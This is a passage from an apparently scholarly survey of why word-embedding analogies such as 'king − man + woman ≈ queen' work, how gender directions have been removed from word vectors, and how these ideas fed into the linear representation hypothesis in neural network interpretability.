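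Averaging over all topics then gives, with Z for a constant,

log p(w) ≈ |v(w)|² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ |v(w) + v(w′)|² / 2d − 2 log Z.

Subtracting the first expression from the second, once for each of the two words, gives PMI. The squared lengths and the constants cancel, which leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ v(w) · v(w′) / d. An even spread is possible only if there are far fewer dimensions than words, so this derivation covers that case, which the earlier one leaves out.

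Some of the model's predictions fit the data. The normalising sum mostly stayed within 10% of its mean across 1,000 random directions. The model also predicts that the squared length of a word's vector rises with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The correlation between the two was 0.75 for vectors trained with an objective derived from the model, but much weaker for word2vec and GloVe.

For each relation in the Google test set, Arora and colleagues also found the single direction that best fits all the offsets. They report an average cosine of 0.51 between individual offsets and this direction, and describe the rest of each offset as similar to random noise. This agrees with the weak but real parallelism that Fournier and colleagues later measured. However, the comparison did not include mismatched pairs, so part of the 0.51 could come from how whole classes of words are arranged.

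Several later researchers reject the model's assumptions. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite measurements by Mimno and Thompson (2017) in which skip-gram vectors were not evenly spread. Allen and Hospedales object to giving each word the same vector as a word and as a neighbour. The PMI table would then consist of dot products of a set of vectors with themselves, so it would have to be positive semi-definite, and PMI tables from typical texts are not. The noise argument is less vulnerable to these objections than the random walk, because it depends only on measurable properties of the vectors. But it assumes the matching ratios, with some noise, and does not explain why text should contain them.

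### Explanations from paraphrase

Another group of theories tries to derive analogies from what words mean in combination. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017) proposed that a word paraphrases a set of words if the same neighbours appear around both. If "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" together, and "queen" paraphrases "woman" and "royal", then we might hope that

v(king) = v(man) + v(royal) and v(queen) = v(woman) + v(royal).

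Subtracting gives v(king) − v(man) = v(queen) − v(woman), as the analogy requires. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the theory's plain sum is correct only if all words are equally frequent. Real word frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few very common words and many rare ones, and Gittens and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of equal frequency is unrealistic. Allen and Hospedales add that the theory requires skip-gram to learn the probability of each neighbour given a word, which skip-gram with negative sampling does not do.

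Allen and Hospedales kept the idea of paraphrase but dropped the assumption about frequencies. They also no longer need a word like "royal". In their version, "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that the pair "man" and "queen" paraphrases the pair "woman" and "king": wherever both words of one pair occur close together, the surrounding words have the same distribution as around the other pair. They show that

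PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ.

The first error term, ρ(c), is the logarithm of p(c | man, queen) / p(c | woman, king), and it is close to zero if the paraphrase is good. The other two terms compare the dependence between the words in each pair. Over all the text, τ measures how much more often "woman" and "king" occur together than they would if they were independent, minus the same quantity for "man" and "queen". σ(c) is the same difference, computed only where c is nearby. Both terms are close to zero if the two pairs have similar dependence.

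This equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it needs no assumption about frequencies or about how vectors are spread. It holds for any four words, including "man", "king", "banana" and "Tuesday", provided that all the probabilities are above zero. It therefore explains analogies only if the errors are small for real analogies and large for other combinations. Allen and Hospedales plotted the errors for the "queen" example but, as Ethayarajh and colleagues note, gave no systematic evidence of this pattern.

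Fournier and Dunbar ran a systematic test using the relations in BATS. The first problem was that most of the terms were undefined, because only 16% of the required word pairs ever occurred together within a five-word window. Skip-gram trained on the same text with the same window still reached its usual accuracy on BATS. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a text and a window large enough to avoid zero counts, but skip-gram evidently learned its offsets without such data.

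For the pairs that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all possible pairs of the ten thousand most frequent words by how well they paraphrased the first pair of the analogy. If good paraphrases explained success on analogies, the correct pair should have ranked near the top. In the eight types of inflection they could measure, its median rank ranged from 1.6 million to 4.5 million out of about 100 million. The correct pair was usually in the top 5%, but more than a million wrong pairs ranked above it. The results still did not support the theory when candidates had to share a word with the correct pair.

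The dependence terms were also much larger than the paraphrase error, more than five times as large for the first type of inflection, so most of the total error came from the part that was supposed to cancel. The estimates are rough because Fournier and Dunbar had to fill in many undefined values, but they are still strong evidence against paraphrase as the reason analogies work. This evidence does not count against the ratio argument, which uses only how often a single word occurs with each neighbour and does not require "woman" and "king" to appear together. Fournier and Dunbar criticise the theories of Arora and Ethayarajh for their strong assumptions but do not test them.

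### Explanations from distance

Ethayarajh and colleagues also asked what has to be true of the words within a pair. A parallelogram has opposite sides of equal length, so they looked for the co-occurrence statistic that fixes the distance between two vectors. They call it the co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y).

If the vectors fit the table exactly, the squared distance between two words is a constant minus a multiple of their csPMI, so words with a higher csPMI are closer together. The theorem states that an analogy holds for a set of word pairs exactly when three conditions are met. First, every pair must have the same csPMI, so the csPMI of "king" and "queen" must equal that of "man" and "woman". Second, the csPMI must also match across the pairs, so the csPMI of "king" and "man" must equal that of "queen" and "woman". Third, the four vectors must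 lie in one plane. Allen and Hospedales had objected to an early version because equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions, since folding a parallelogram along its diagonal doesn't change the lengths of its sides.

In its current form, the proof also assumes that every word occurs near itself at the same rate, and that each word's neighbour vector is a fixed multiple of its word vector. Allen and Hospedales objected to Arora's single vectors because a typical PMI table does not allow an exact fit of that kind, and the same objection applies to the second assumption. Fournier and Dunbar consider the plane condition unlikely too, because measured offsets are far from parallel.

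The evidence for csPMI is moderate. Over random word pairs from Wikipedia, negative csPMI had a correlation of 0.50 with the squared distance between the word vectors. Across the 14 relations in the Google test set, accuracy was lower when csPMI had a higher variance between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. Countries and their capitals had a variance of about 0.5 and an accuracy of 93%, while currencies had a variance of 4.0 and an accuracy of 9%. The pattern has exceptions. For example, the past tense had a lower variance than family relations (1.0 versus 2.9) but also a lower accuracy (65% versus 84%).

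Frequency could explain some of the correlation. A country and its currency occurred together a median of 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with 980 times for a country and its capital. Rare pairs have noisier counts, and skip-gram fits them less closely. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention both effects. Either one could lower accuracy and raise the variance of csPMI, even if csPMI played no special role.

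### Words as lists of attributes

None of these theories explains why the ratios in ordinary text should match. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the match by assuming that each word has attributes with two possible values, such as male or female and royal or not royal, and that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others.

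In the simplest version, both values of each attribute are equally common. To find how many times as often two words occur together as they would by chance, we multiply one factor for each attribute. The factor is 1 + s if the words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute. If gender has a strength of 7/9, its factor is 16/9 for "he" and "king", which are both male, and 2/9 for "he" and "queen". The other factors are the same for "king" and "queen", so they cancel when we divide the product for "he" and "king" by the product for "he" and "queen", and the ratio is 8. "Man" and "woman" have different other factors from "king" and "queen", but these also cancel, so the ratio is still 8.

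Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If we write the values of attribute k for two words as aₖ and bₖ, each either +1 or −1, then

PMI = constant + γ₁a₁b₁ + γ₂a₂b₂ + …,

where γ is half the logarithm of (1 + s)/(1 − s). For gender, γ is half of 2.08, or 1.04. A vector with one entry per attribute, equal to the square root of γ times the word's value, reproduces every PMI value up to the constant. Changing "king" to "queen" flips the sign of one entry, and so does changing "man" to "woman". The offsets are identical.

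The model also explains why a few hundred dimensions can be enough. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a PMI table with 65,536 entries, but eight dimensions and the constant reproduce the table exactly.

The best single dimension for approximating the table captures the strongest attribute, the next captures the second strongest, and so on. As dimensions are added, analogies that depend on strong attributes should therefore start to work before those that depend on weak ones. Once there are as many dimensions as attributes, accuracy on all analogies in the model reaches 100% and stays there.

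Some vectors approximate the co-occurrence ratios themselves instead of their logarithms. Because the ratios are products, these vectors have dimensions for single attributes, followed by dimensions for combinations of attributes. For example, a dimension might multiply gender by royalty, with male and royal as +1. "King" and "woman" then get +1, while "man" and "queen" get −1, so king − man + woman gives 3 instead of the −1 of "queen". The combined dimensions damage the analogies, so accuracy should rise and then fall as dimensions are added. When Korchinski and colleagues built vectors from Wikipedia with a 10,000-word vocabulary, the logarithms did give higher accuracy than the ratios, and accuracy levelled off as the vectors grew longer.

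These agreements are weaker evidence than successful predictions would be, because Korchinski and colleagues designed the model to explain patterns that were already known. For example, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Solvable dynamics of self-supervised word embeddings and the emergence of analogical reasoning* that the most important dimensions of the ratio table already separate aspects of meaning, and that analogies at first improve as one adds more of these dimensions.

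The model also has to work when some combinations of attributes have no word. English has no female counterpart for most male-sounding words, and no royal counterpart for most others. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the possible words at random, which removed more than 97% of the table, and added noise to the remaining counts. The analogies still worked well when the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. With enough noise and many more dimensions, they failed because the additional dimensions captured only noise.

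Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) found that analogies survived even after they removed from the training text every direct co-occurrence within the pairs of a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain this result. In the attribute model with eight attributes, the removal changes only 256 of the 65,536 entries in the table, too few to disturb the main dimensions. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the corresponding entries from the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell only slightly.

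The experiment is hard to explain if csPMI is the cause of constant offsets. The csPMI of "king" and "queen" depends on how often the two words occur together, and it has no finite value if they never do. The ratio argument doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how often each word occurs with third words such as "he" and "crown", which remain in the text.

Korchinski and colleagues also disagree with Arora and colleagues' assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. If they were, every dimension of the PMI table would be equally important. In the Wikipedia table, the dimensions vary widely in importance, as one would expect if attributes differ in strength.

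The independence of attributes is still an assumption. Korchinski and colleagues note that it oversimplifies, because some words have several meanings and some attributes form hierarchies, in which one attribute matters only for words that already have another. Full independence would make all offsets for an attribute exactly parallel, whereas the offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured were only weakly aligned. Noise in the counts and in training could explain part of that gap, but for most relations an attribute's effect on a word's neighbours probably depends a good deal on the word.

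## Attempts to remove a gender direction from word vectors

If word vectors represent gender with a single direction, then removing that direction from a vector should remove its information about gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) developed a method for this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They wanted to keep gender stereotypes in word vectors from influencing software such as search engines, and they credit Schmidt (2015) with independently developing a simpler method. Their work was also an early test of concept directions by intervention, because it changed the vectors instead of only measuring them.

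### Finding the direction and projecting it out

Bolukbasi and colleagues used word2vec vectors with 300 entries, trained on Google News and scaled to length 1. They computed the offsets for ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". They acknowledge that these offsets are not parallel, partly because words like "man" have several uses. To find what the offsets share, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. One direction accounted for most of the variation in the offsets, far more than any direction does for ten random vectors. They took this direction, as a vector of length 1, to be the gender direction g.

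The next step, neutralising, applies to words that should have no gender, such as "nurse". It subtracts the part of the vector that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g.

The result has a dot product of zero with g, and the method then rescales it to length 1. To decide which words to leave unchanged, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew up a list of 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions. They then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million words in the full vocabulary.

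Neutralising does not guarantee that a word is equally close to both words of a pair. "Babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and some of that difference could lie outside g. The last step, equalising, therefore replaces the parts of the pair's vectors that lie outside g with their average, and gives the two words equal but opposite components along g. Every neutralised word is then exactly as far from "grandmother" as from "grandfather".

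To measure the effect, Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program search for pairs of words that lie close together and whose offset points in nearly the same direction as the one from "he" to "she". Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. Removing the gender direction reduced the share of pairs that a majority considered stereotyped, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", from 19% to 6%. The number of appropriate pairs, such as "queen" and "king", stayed about the same, as did accuracy on a standard analogy benchmark, at 57.0%.

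The drop from 19% to 6% is weaker evidence than it seems, because it confirms that the direction was removed but not that the information about gender was removed. After "she" and "he" are equalised, the offset between them lies entirely along g, while the offset between two neutralised words has no component along g. The cosine between these offsets is therefore zero, so the search could no longer favour a pair like "sewing" and "carpentry", whatever else their vectors contained.

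Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how neutral words relate to one another. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" among the occupations nearest the softball end of a scale from "softball" to "football". They called the improvement promising but had no independent measure of how much of this indirect bias remained.

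### The biased analogies

The analogy in the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) depends on the rule that a program may not answer with a word from the question. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed the rule and tested the same vectors. The answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer", and the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

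The new answers do not show that the vectors are free of bias. Without the rule, the offset method usually repeats a word from the question, so it may well return "doctor" even if the vector for "doctor" is biased towards men. Nissim and colleagues stress that word vectors do encode human biases, but conclude that analogies are probably the wrong tool for detecting them.

The search used by Bolukbasi and colleagues leaves fewer choices to the person asking, but its answers depend on arbitrary settings. With the original settings, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" gives "midwife". A stricter limit on the distance between "doctor" and the answer gives "doctors", and expanding the vocabulary from 50,000 to 100,000 words gives "gynecologist". Researchers can also report results selectively. Nissim and colleagues found that Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed their questions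 in a study of racial bias but, by looking further down the list of results, had still found answers that seemed to confirm the bias.

### What remained after the projection

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender in debiased vectors without using the gender direction. They excluded words that are gendered by definition and took the 500 most female and 500 most male of the rest, ranked by their original projection on the offset between "he" and "she". A clustering algorithm then divided the 1,000 debiased vectors into two groups without using these labels. In a second test, a nonlinear classifier was trained on the labels of 1,000 words and predicted those of 4,000 others. They also measured how well a word's original bias correlated with the proportion of male- or female-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

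They repeated the tests on vectors from Zhao and colleagues (2018), who had trained a version of GloVe to concentrate gender in the last entry of each vector so that users could drop that entry. Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows.

| Test | Word2vec, original | Word2vec, debiased | GloVe, standard | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
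| Accuracy of the classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first entry of each vector is the gender direction:

- nurse (0.4, 0.9, 0.2)
- receptionist (0.4, 0.8, 0.3)
- captain (−0.4, 0.2, 0.9)
- architect (−0.4, 0.3, 0.8)

Neutralising sets the first entry to zero. The cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" is still 0.99 afterwards, compared with 0.42 between "nurse" and "captain". Checking whether the second entry is larger than the third recovers all four labels.

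Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. There are two ways to explain why a classifier can still guess a word's old gender label after the direction is removed. Gender may occupy several dimensions, so one direction could never describe it adequately. Or gender may have one direction, while other features with their own directions, such as sport or parenthood, are correlated with gender in the training text. The most male words in the experiment included "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female included "mums" and "breastfeeding". A vector that still encodes sport would help a classifier guess the old label even if nothing in the vector represented gender itself.

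The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the labels record only which words leaned towards "he" or "she" before the removal. It does refute the assumption that removing one direction removes the information. But if activations or word vectors are sums of features, some information should remain whenever the features are correlated, so the result is not evidence against the sum meaning of the linear representation hypothesis.

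The remaining bias could also have come from treating a curved structure as straight. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this by replacing principal component analysis with a version that can find curved structure. None of their five nonlinear variants did noticeably better than the original method, and they concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the bias. This supports linearity only to a limited extent, because the original method leaves so much bias in place. The choice of word pairs may matter more. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that under certain conditions projecting out the gender direction is equivalent to training on unbiased text, but warned that an incomplete set of word pairs leaves traces of gender.

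### Blocking every linear classifier

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to ensure that no linear classifier could predict gender better than by guessing, whereas earlier methods removed a direction chosen in advance. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction that the classifier uses. It repeats these steps on what is left until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

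Ravfogel and colleagues applied their method to GloVe vectors, with labels again based on the offset between "he" and "she". A linear classifier separated the two classes perfectly at first, as expected when a direction defines the labels. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the offsets of ten hand-picked pairs reduced it only to 80.7%. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

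That estimate reflects the procedure more than the vectors. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between the average male and female vectors. This one projection reduced accuracy to 50.6%, a level that iterative projection took 14 rounds to reach. In the iterative method, each classifier's direction depends mainly on words near the boundary between the classes, so removing it can leave the averages far apart.

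In the four-word example, the averages of the two classes differ by (0.8, 0.6, −0.6). Removing that direction makes "nurse" identical to "architect" and "receptionist" identical to "captain", so the labels can no longer be recovered from the vectors. Removing only the first entry left them recoverable because the classes also differed in the other entries.

The extra rounds of projection had seemed useful because they raised the agreement between the vectors and human ratings of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed their single projection with 34 random ones and got an average of 0.478, so the improvement had little to do with gender.

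*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that linear predictors of a class can do no better than ignoring the vector if and only if every class has the same average vector. A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average vector, so if all classes have the same average vector, the predictor's average output is the same for each class. Under any convex loss, such as the usual training objective for logistic regression, variation around that average output cannot help, so a predictor that ignores the vector does at least as well. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, some linear predictor does better than ignoring the vector.

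Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors. It first rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions, then removes the directions correlated with the label and reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a label with two values. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left some linear information.

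The theorem holds for any two classes with different averages, even classes that do not correspond to a single underlying feature. The success of a one-direction eraser is therefore not evidence that a model represents gender as one direction. The iterative method removes many directions, but this does not show that gender has many dimensions.

Researchers learn more about a model from erasure when they measure the effect on its behaviour. Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech before every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This suggests that the model relies on linear information about parts of speech. The size of the effect is less certain, because another method that also blocks linear prediction of parts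 of speech raised the error to 3.24, presumably by damaging more unrelated information.

A classifier can still treat women and men unequally when gender cannot be linearly predicted across the whole dataset. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, the gap between women and men in how often a classifier correctly recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the altered vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. One possible reason, a problem Ravfogel and colleagues had described, is that gender can still be predictable within a profession, such as nursing, even when it is unpredictable over all biographies.

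### What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

Two classes can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one class has vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But multiplying the two entries gives 1 for every member of the first class and −1 for every member of the second. A straight line can also classify three of the four points correctly, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem concerns convex losses, not accuracy.

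Real word vectors retain nonlinear information too. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender labels with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of iterative projection, and with 81.6% accuracy after the single projection between averages. The result depends on the classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues report that, on their vectors, the kind of curved-boundary classifier Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance. The network may have recognised topics that correlate with gender instead of a nonlinear representation of gender itself.

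Gender information that nonlinear classifiers can recover is difficult to remove. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other content, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that brings the accuracy of nonlinear probes for gender in GloVe vectors close to chance, but gender becomes harder to recover only as the method keeps fewer dimensions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much useful information was lost at each step of erasure. They found that more of it survived in the representations of more capable models, which separate different attributes more cleanly.

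## How the idea passed from word vectors to neural network interpretability

While Bolukbasi and colleagues were trying to remove a gender direction from word vectors, other researchers had begun to do similar arithmetic in networks that generate pictures. Some later researchers copied the word-vector arithmetic, but others started from linear classifiers or individual neurons. The citations therefore support only part of the usual account, in which the "queen" example showed that word vectors have meaningful directions, researchers then found such directions in deeper networks, and eventually they stated the pattern as the linear representation hypothesis.

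### Arithmetic on generated faces

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) describes an experiment modelled directly on the "queen" example. A generative adversarial network has two competing networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, Z, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Radford and colleagues used 100 numbers for Z and trained the networks on about 350,000 pictures of faces.

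After training, they picked out generated faces with particular traits and did arithmetic on the Z vectors behind them. In one example they computed

man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses,

and the generator turned the result into a woman with glasses. The results were unstable when each term came from a single face, but consistent when each term was the average of three. The same sums on the pixels of the images gave only a noisy overlap, because the faces did not line up. Radford and colleagues also made a "turn" vector from averages of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding different amounts of it to random faces reliably changed their pose, so the arithmetic now covered a trait that varies by degrees.

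This experiment avoids one weakness of the analogy test, which picks the nearest permitted word and so hides how far the target is from "queen". A generator draws whatever the vector specifies, so an inexact result would be visible. But the evidence is a few selected pictures without a score, so it is hard to say how often the arithmetic fails.

Z also differs from word vectors in that its entries are random rather than learned, and training determines only how the generator uses them. The face experiment is therefore evidence for the steering meaning of "linear", but it does not show how a network represents the text or images it is given.

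The same paper contains another experiment, which it does not connect to the word-vector arithmetic. Radford and colleagues took 150 generated images of bedrooms, drew 52 boxes around windows by hand, and trained a logistic regression to recognise windows from the activations of one of the generator's layers. They then switched off all 200 feature maps (grids of activations, one for each pattern the layer detects) that the classifier had given a positive weight. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put doors or mirrors in their place. It later became standard in interpretability research to find a concept with a linear classifier and then intervene on it.

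### From some directions to the whole vector

In 2016 the researcher Gabriel Goh took the idea further in a blog post, *Decoding The Thought Vector*, about networks in which an encoder compresses an input into a short "thought vector" and a decoder turns that vector into an output. His main evidence for meaningful directions came from faces. Tom White had averaged the vectors of several smiling faces to get a "smile vector", and adding it to another face's vector made the decoded face smile.

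Goh proposed to follow the "dogma that directions are meanings" to its conclusion. If some directions have meanings, perhaps the whole vector is a sum of such directions, which he called atoms, each multiplied by an amount. For a picture of a short-haired man in sunglasses, the sum might contain one atom for short hair, one for man and one for sunglasses. Only a few of the amounts should be nonzero for any one input. This makes it possible to identify which atoms are present even when a network uses many more of them than the vector has entries. Goh credited Arora and colleagues with finding such sparse structure in word2vec, so word vectors contributed to his argument through later research on them rather than through the "queen" example.

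He tested the idea by using an algorithm to search for a set of atoms whose sparse sums would reproduce a network's vectors. In a network trained on faces, it found atoms for lighting, facial hair, expression and the angle of the head. In a network that writes captions, the vector for a picture of a woman with a dog broke down into "dog", "woman at counter", "woman in front of cake" and "holding a cat". The network had wrongly captioned the picture as a woman holding a cat, so the decomposition helped locate the mistake.

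Adding the atoms did not always add their meanings. When Goh combined the atom for "statue" with others to try to get a statue of a man on a snowboard, the network's output described a statue of a man on a horse. Combining two unrelated sentences often made the output jump from one to the other, depending on their weights. Goh attributed this to the decoder, which had no training examples of a statue on a snowboard. He left open whether networks really represent data as sparse sums or whether such sums are only an approximation.

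The post contained both the sum meaning of the hypothesis and the idea of having more features than dimensions, six years before either became widely known in interpretability research. The step from single directions to a complete sum is larger than the "small leap" Goh called it, because we can find a direction for smiles without knowing what the rest of the vector is made of.

### A neuron for sentiment and vectors for chosen concepts

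Radford returned to the subject with Jozefowicz and Sutskever in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, then trained a linear classifier to predict sentiment from the network's 4,096 units. A single unit carried most of the information about sentiment. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

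A neuron is a special case of a direction. In a layer with three neurons, for example, the second neuron corresponds to the direction (0, 1, 0), and the dot product of this direction with the activation is the value of that neuron. The sentiment neuron therefore fits the claim that concepts have directions, but researchers found it without subtracting one vector from another or relying on equal offsets between pairs.

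Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through an image classifier, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the activations from the striped pictures.

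The next step measures whether the concept affects a decision. For each picture of a zebra, one computes how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activation moved slightly along v:

S = ∇h(x) · v,

where x is the activation, h is the part of the network that turns it into the zebra score, and ∇h(x) lists how sensitive the score is to each entry. If the sensitivities are (2, −0.5) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so a little more of the concept would raise the score. The final result is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. A linear classifier also returns a direction for two sets of random pictures, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and required the scores for a real concept to differ consistently from those for random ones.

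With this method, researchers could look for a direction for any concept they could illustrate with examples. The 2013 test had covered relations between words, such as male to female or country to capital, but researchers can look for a "striped" direction without matching pairs. The method also requires weaker assumptions about the network, because a boundary between striped and other pictures can be useful even if the activation is not a sum of concepts.

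### How "king" and "queen" appear in the 2022 paper

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues stated the hypothesis in the form most researchers now cite. Nearly all of them worked at the AI company Anthropic. They define a linear representation as the same kind of sum that Goh proposed, with features in place of atoms. They add that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear.

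Elhage and colleagues list five kinds of findings as motivation for their paper. The first two are vector arithmetic on words, including the "queen" equation, and vector arithmetic on faces. The other three are that some neurons respond to a recognisable property, that similar neurons appear in different networks, and that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Their examples include the sentiment neuron and neurons in vision networks that detect curves or objects. They also cite researchers who doubted that such neurons represent what they seem to represent.

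A few paragraphs later they write that "'gender' and 'royalty' appear to correspond to directions" in word vectors. In the next sentence they say that interpretable neurons are directions too. They thus present word vectors and neurons as examples of the same claim, without giving either priority.

When Elhage and colleagues first give the "queen" analogy, they qualify it with "but see" and a reference to Levy and Goldberg, who had shown that the offset method amounts to combining three similarities. But they carelessly write the analogy with an equals sign, although "queen" was only the nearest permitted word.

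Their theoretical arguments for linearity concern networks built from layers of weighted sums and do not depend on word vectors. First, a neuron responds more strongly the better its input matches its weights, so even a simple pattern detector produces an amount that can serve as a feature's value. Second, a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction, whereas a nonlinear code would take several layers to read. Third, what a network learns about a direction in one situation can carry over to others, which reduces the training data it needs. The explanations of word-vector offsets start instead from the ratios with which words occur together.

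Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Their example is curve detectors in vision networks. They also considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but this would leave out any chemical structure that a protein-folding program discovered before chemists did. Under the neuron-based definition, the hypothesis extends to properties that nobody has named, whereas Kim and colleagues' method requires a person to choose the concept first.

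Word vectors matter in one part of the paper, the discussion of which directions to examine. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix M and multiply the weights applied to the vectors by its inverse, M⁻¹, the model behaves exactly as before, although every entry of every vector may be different. Single entries therefore have no special status, and researchers need another way to find a direction, such as subtracting "man" from "woman". In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, the entries are special, so it makes sense to study individual neurons. The entries of a transformer's residual stream have no special status, so word vectors are a closer model for it than the neurons of a vision network.

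### Sources other than word vectors

Elhage and colleagues took the idea of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, from research on vision. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to several unrelated things, and researchers suggested in 2020 that this happens because the network fits more features into a layer than the layer has neurons. If features do not match neurons one to one, they may still match directions that involve many neurons. This argument for directions does not rely on word analogies.

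The study of distributed representations, which includes Hinton's family-tree network, is a still older source of the idea. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from Simon Thorpe's 1989 work, in which a group of neurons represents sixteen items made from four shapes and four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each item, such as "red triangle". A second code uses eight neurons, four for shapes and four for colours. A third uses only four, giving each item one of the sixteen possible patterns of active and inactive neurons. "Distributed" can therefore mean that a code separates the features, as the eight-neuron code does, or that it represents more items than it has neurons, as the four-neuron code does. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that directions in activation space are a common idea in this literature, but that they had not found a name there for the hypothesis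 itself, perhaps through their own ignorance.

Linear probes have a separate history. Lee and colleagues trace the question of whether a straight boundary can separate two classes to Minsky and Papert in 1968. They name Alain and Bengio (2017) as an influential early example of training linear classifiers on a network's layers to see how easily information can be read from each. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning used a probe to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, and kept it linear so that the probe itself could not learn to parse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the influence of such studies but leave them out of their main survey because they used linearity to restrict the probe rather than to make a claim about the network.

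The original reference list of *Toy Models of Superposition* has 57 entries, but none on linear probes or concept activation vectors, although Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both *Toy Models* and the paper on concept activation vectors. The list also omits Goh's post, although *Toy Models* thanks Goh for detailed feedback. A later edition adds that assuming something like superposition had already helped researchers find interpretable structure, a description that fits Goh's method. It also thanks two readers for related work that the first edition had missed.

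Several other people link these lines of research. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote one of the word2vec papers and the sentiment neuron paper. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, worked with Radford and Goh on a 2021 study of neurons. These overlaps make it likely that ideas passed between the groups, but they don't show which results depended on which.

Radford's work on faces depended most directly on the 2013 result, because it copied its arithmetic. Goh drew mainly on the work on faces and partly on later studies of word vectors. The sentiment neuron and concept activation vectors required only a network and a linear classifier. Without the "queen" example, researchers would still have had reasons to propose the hypothesis in 2022, based on the neurons, the probes and the arguments about layers, but they would have lacked its most memorable illustration.

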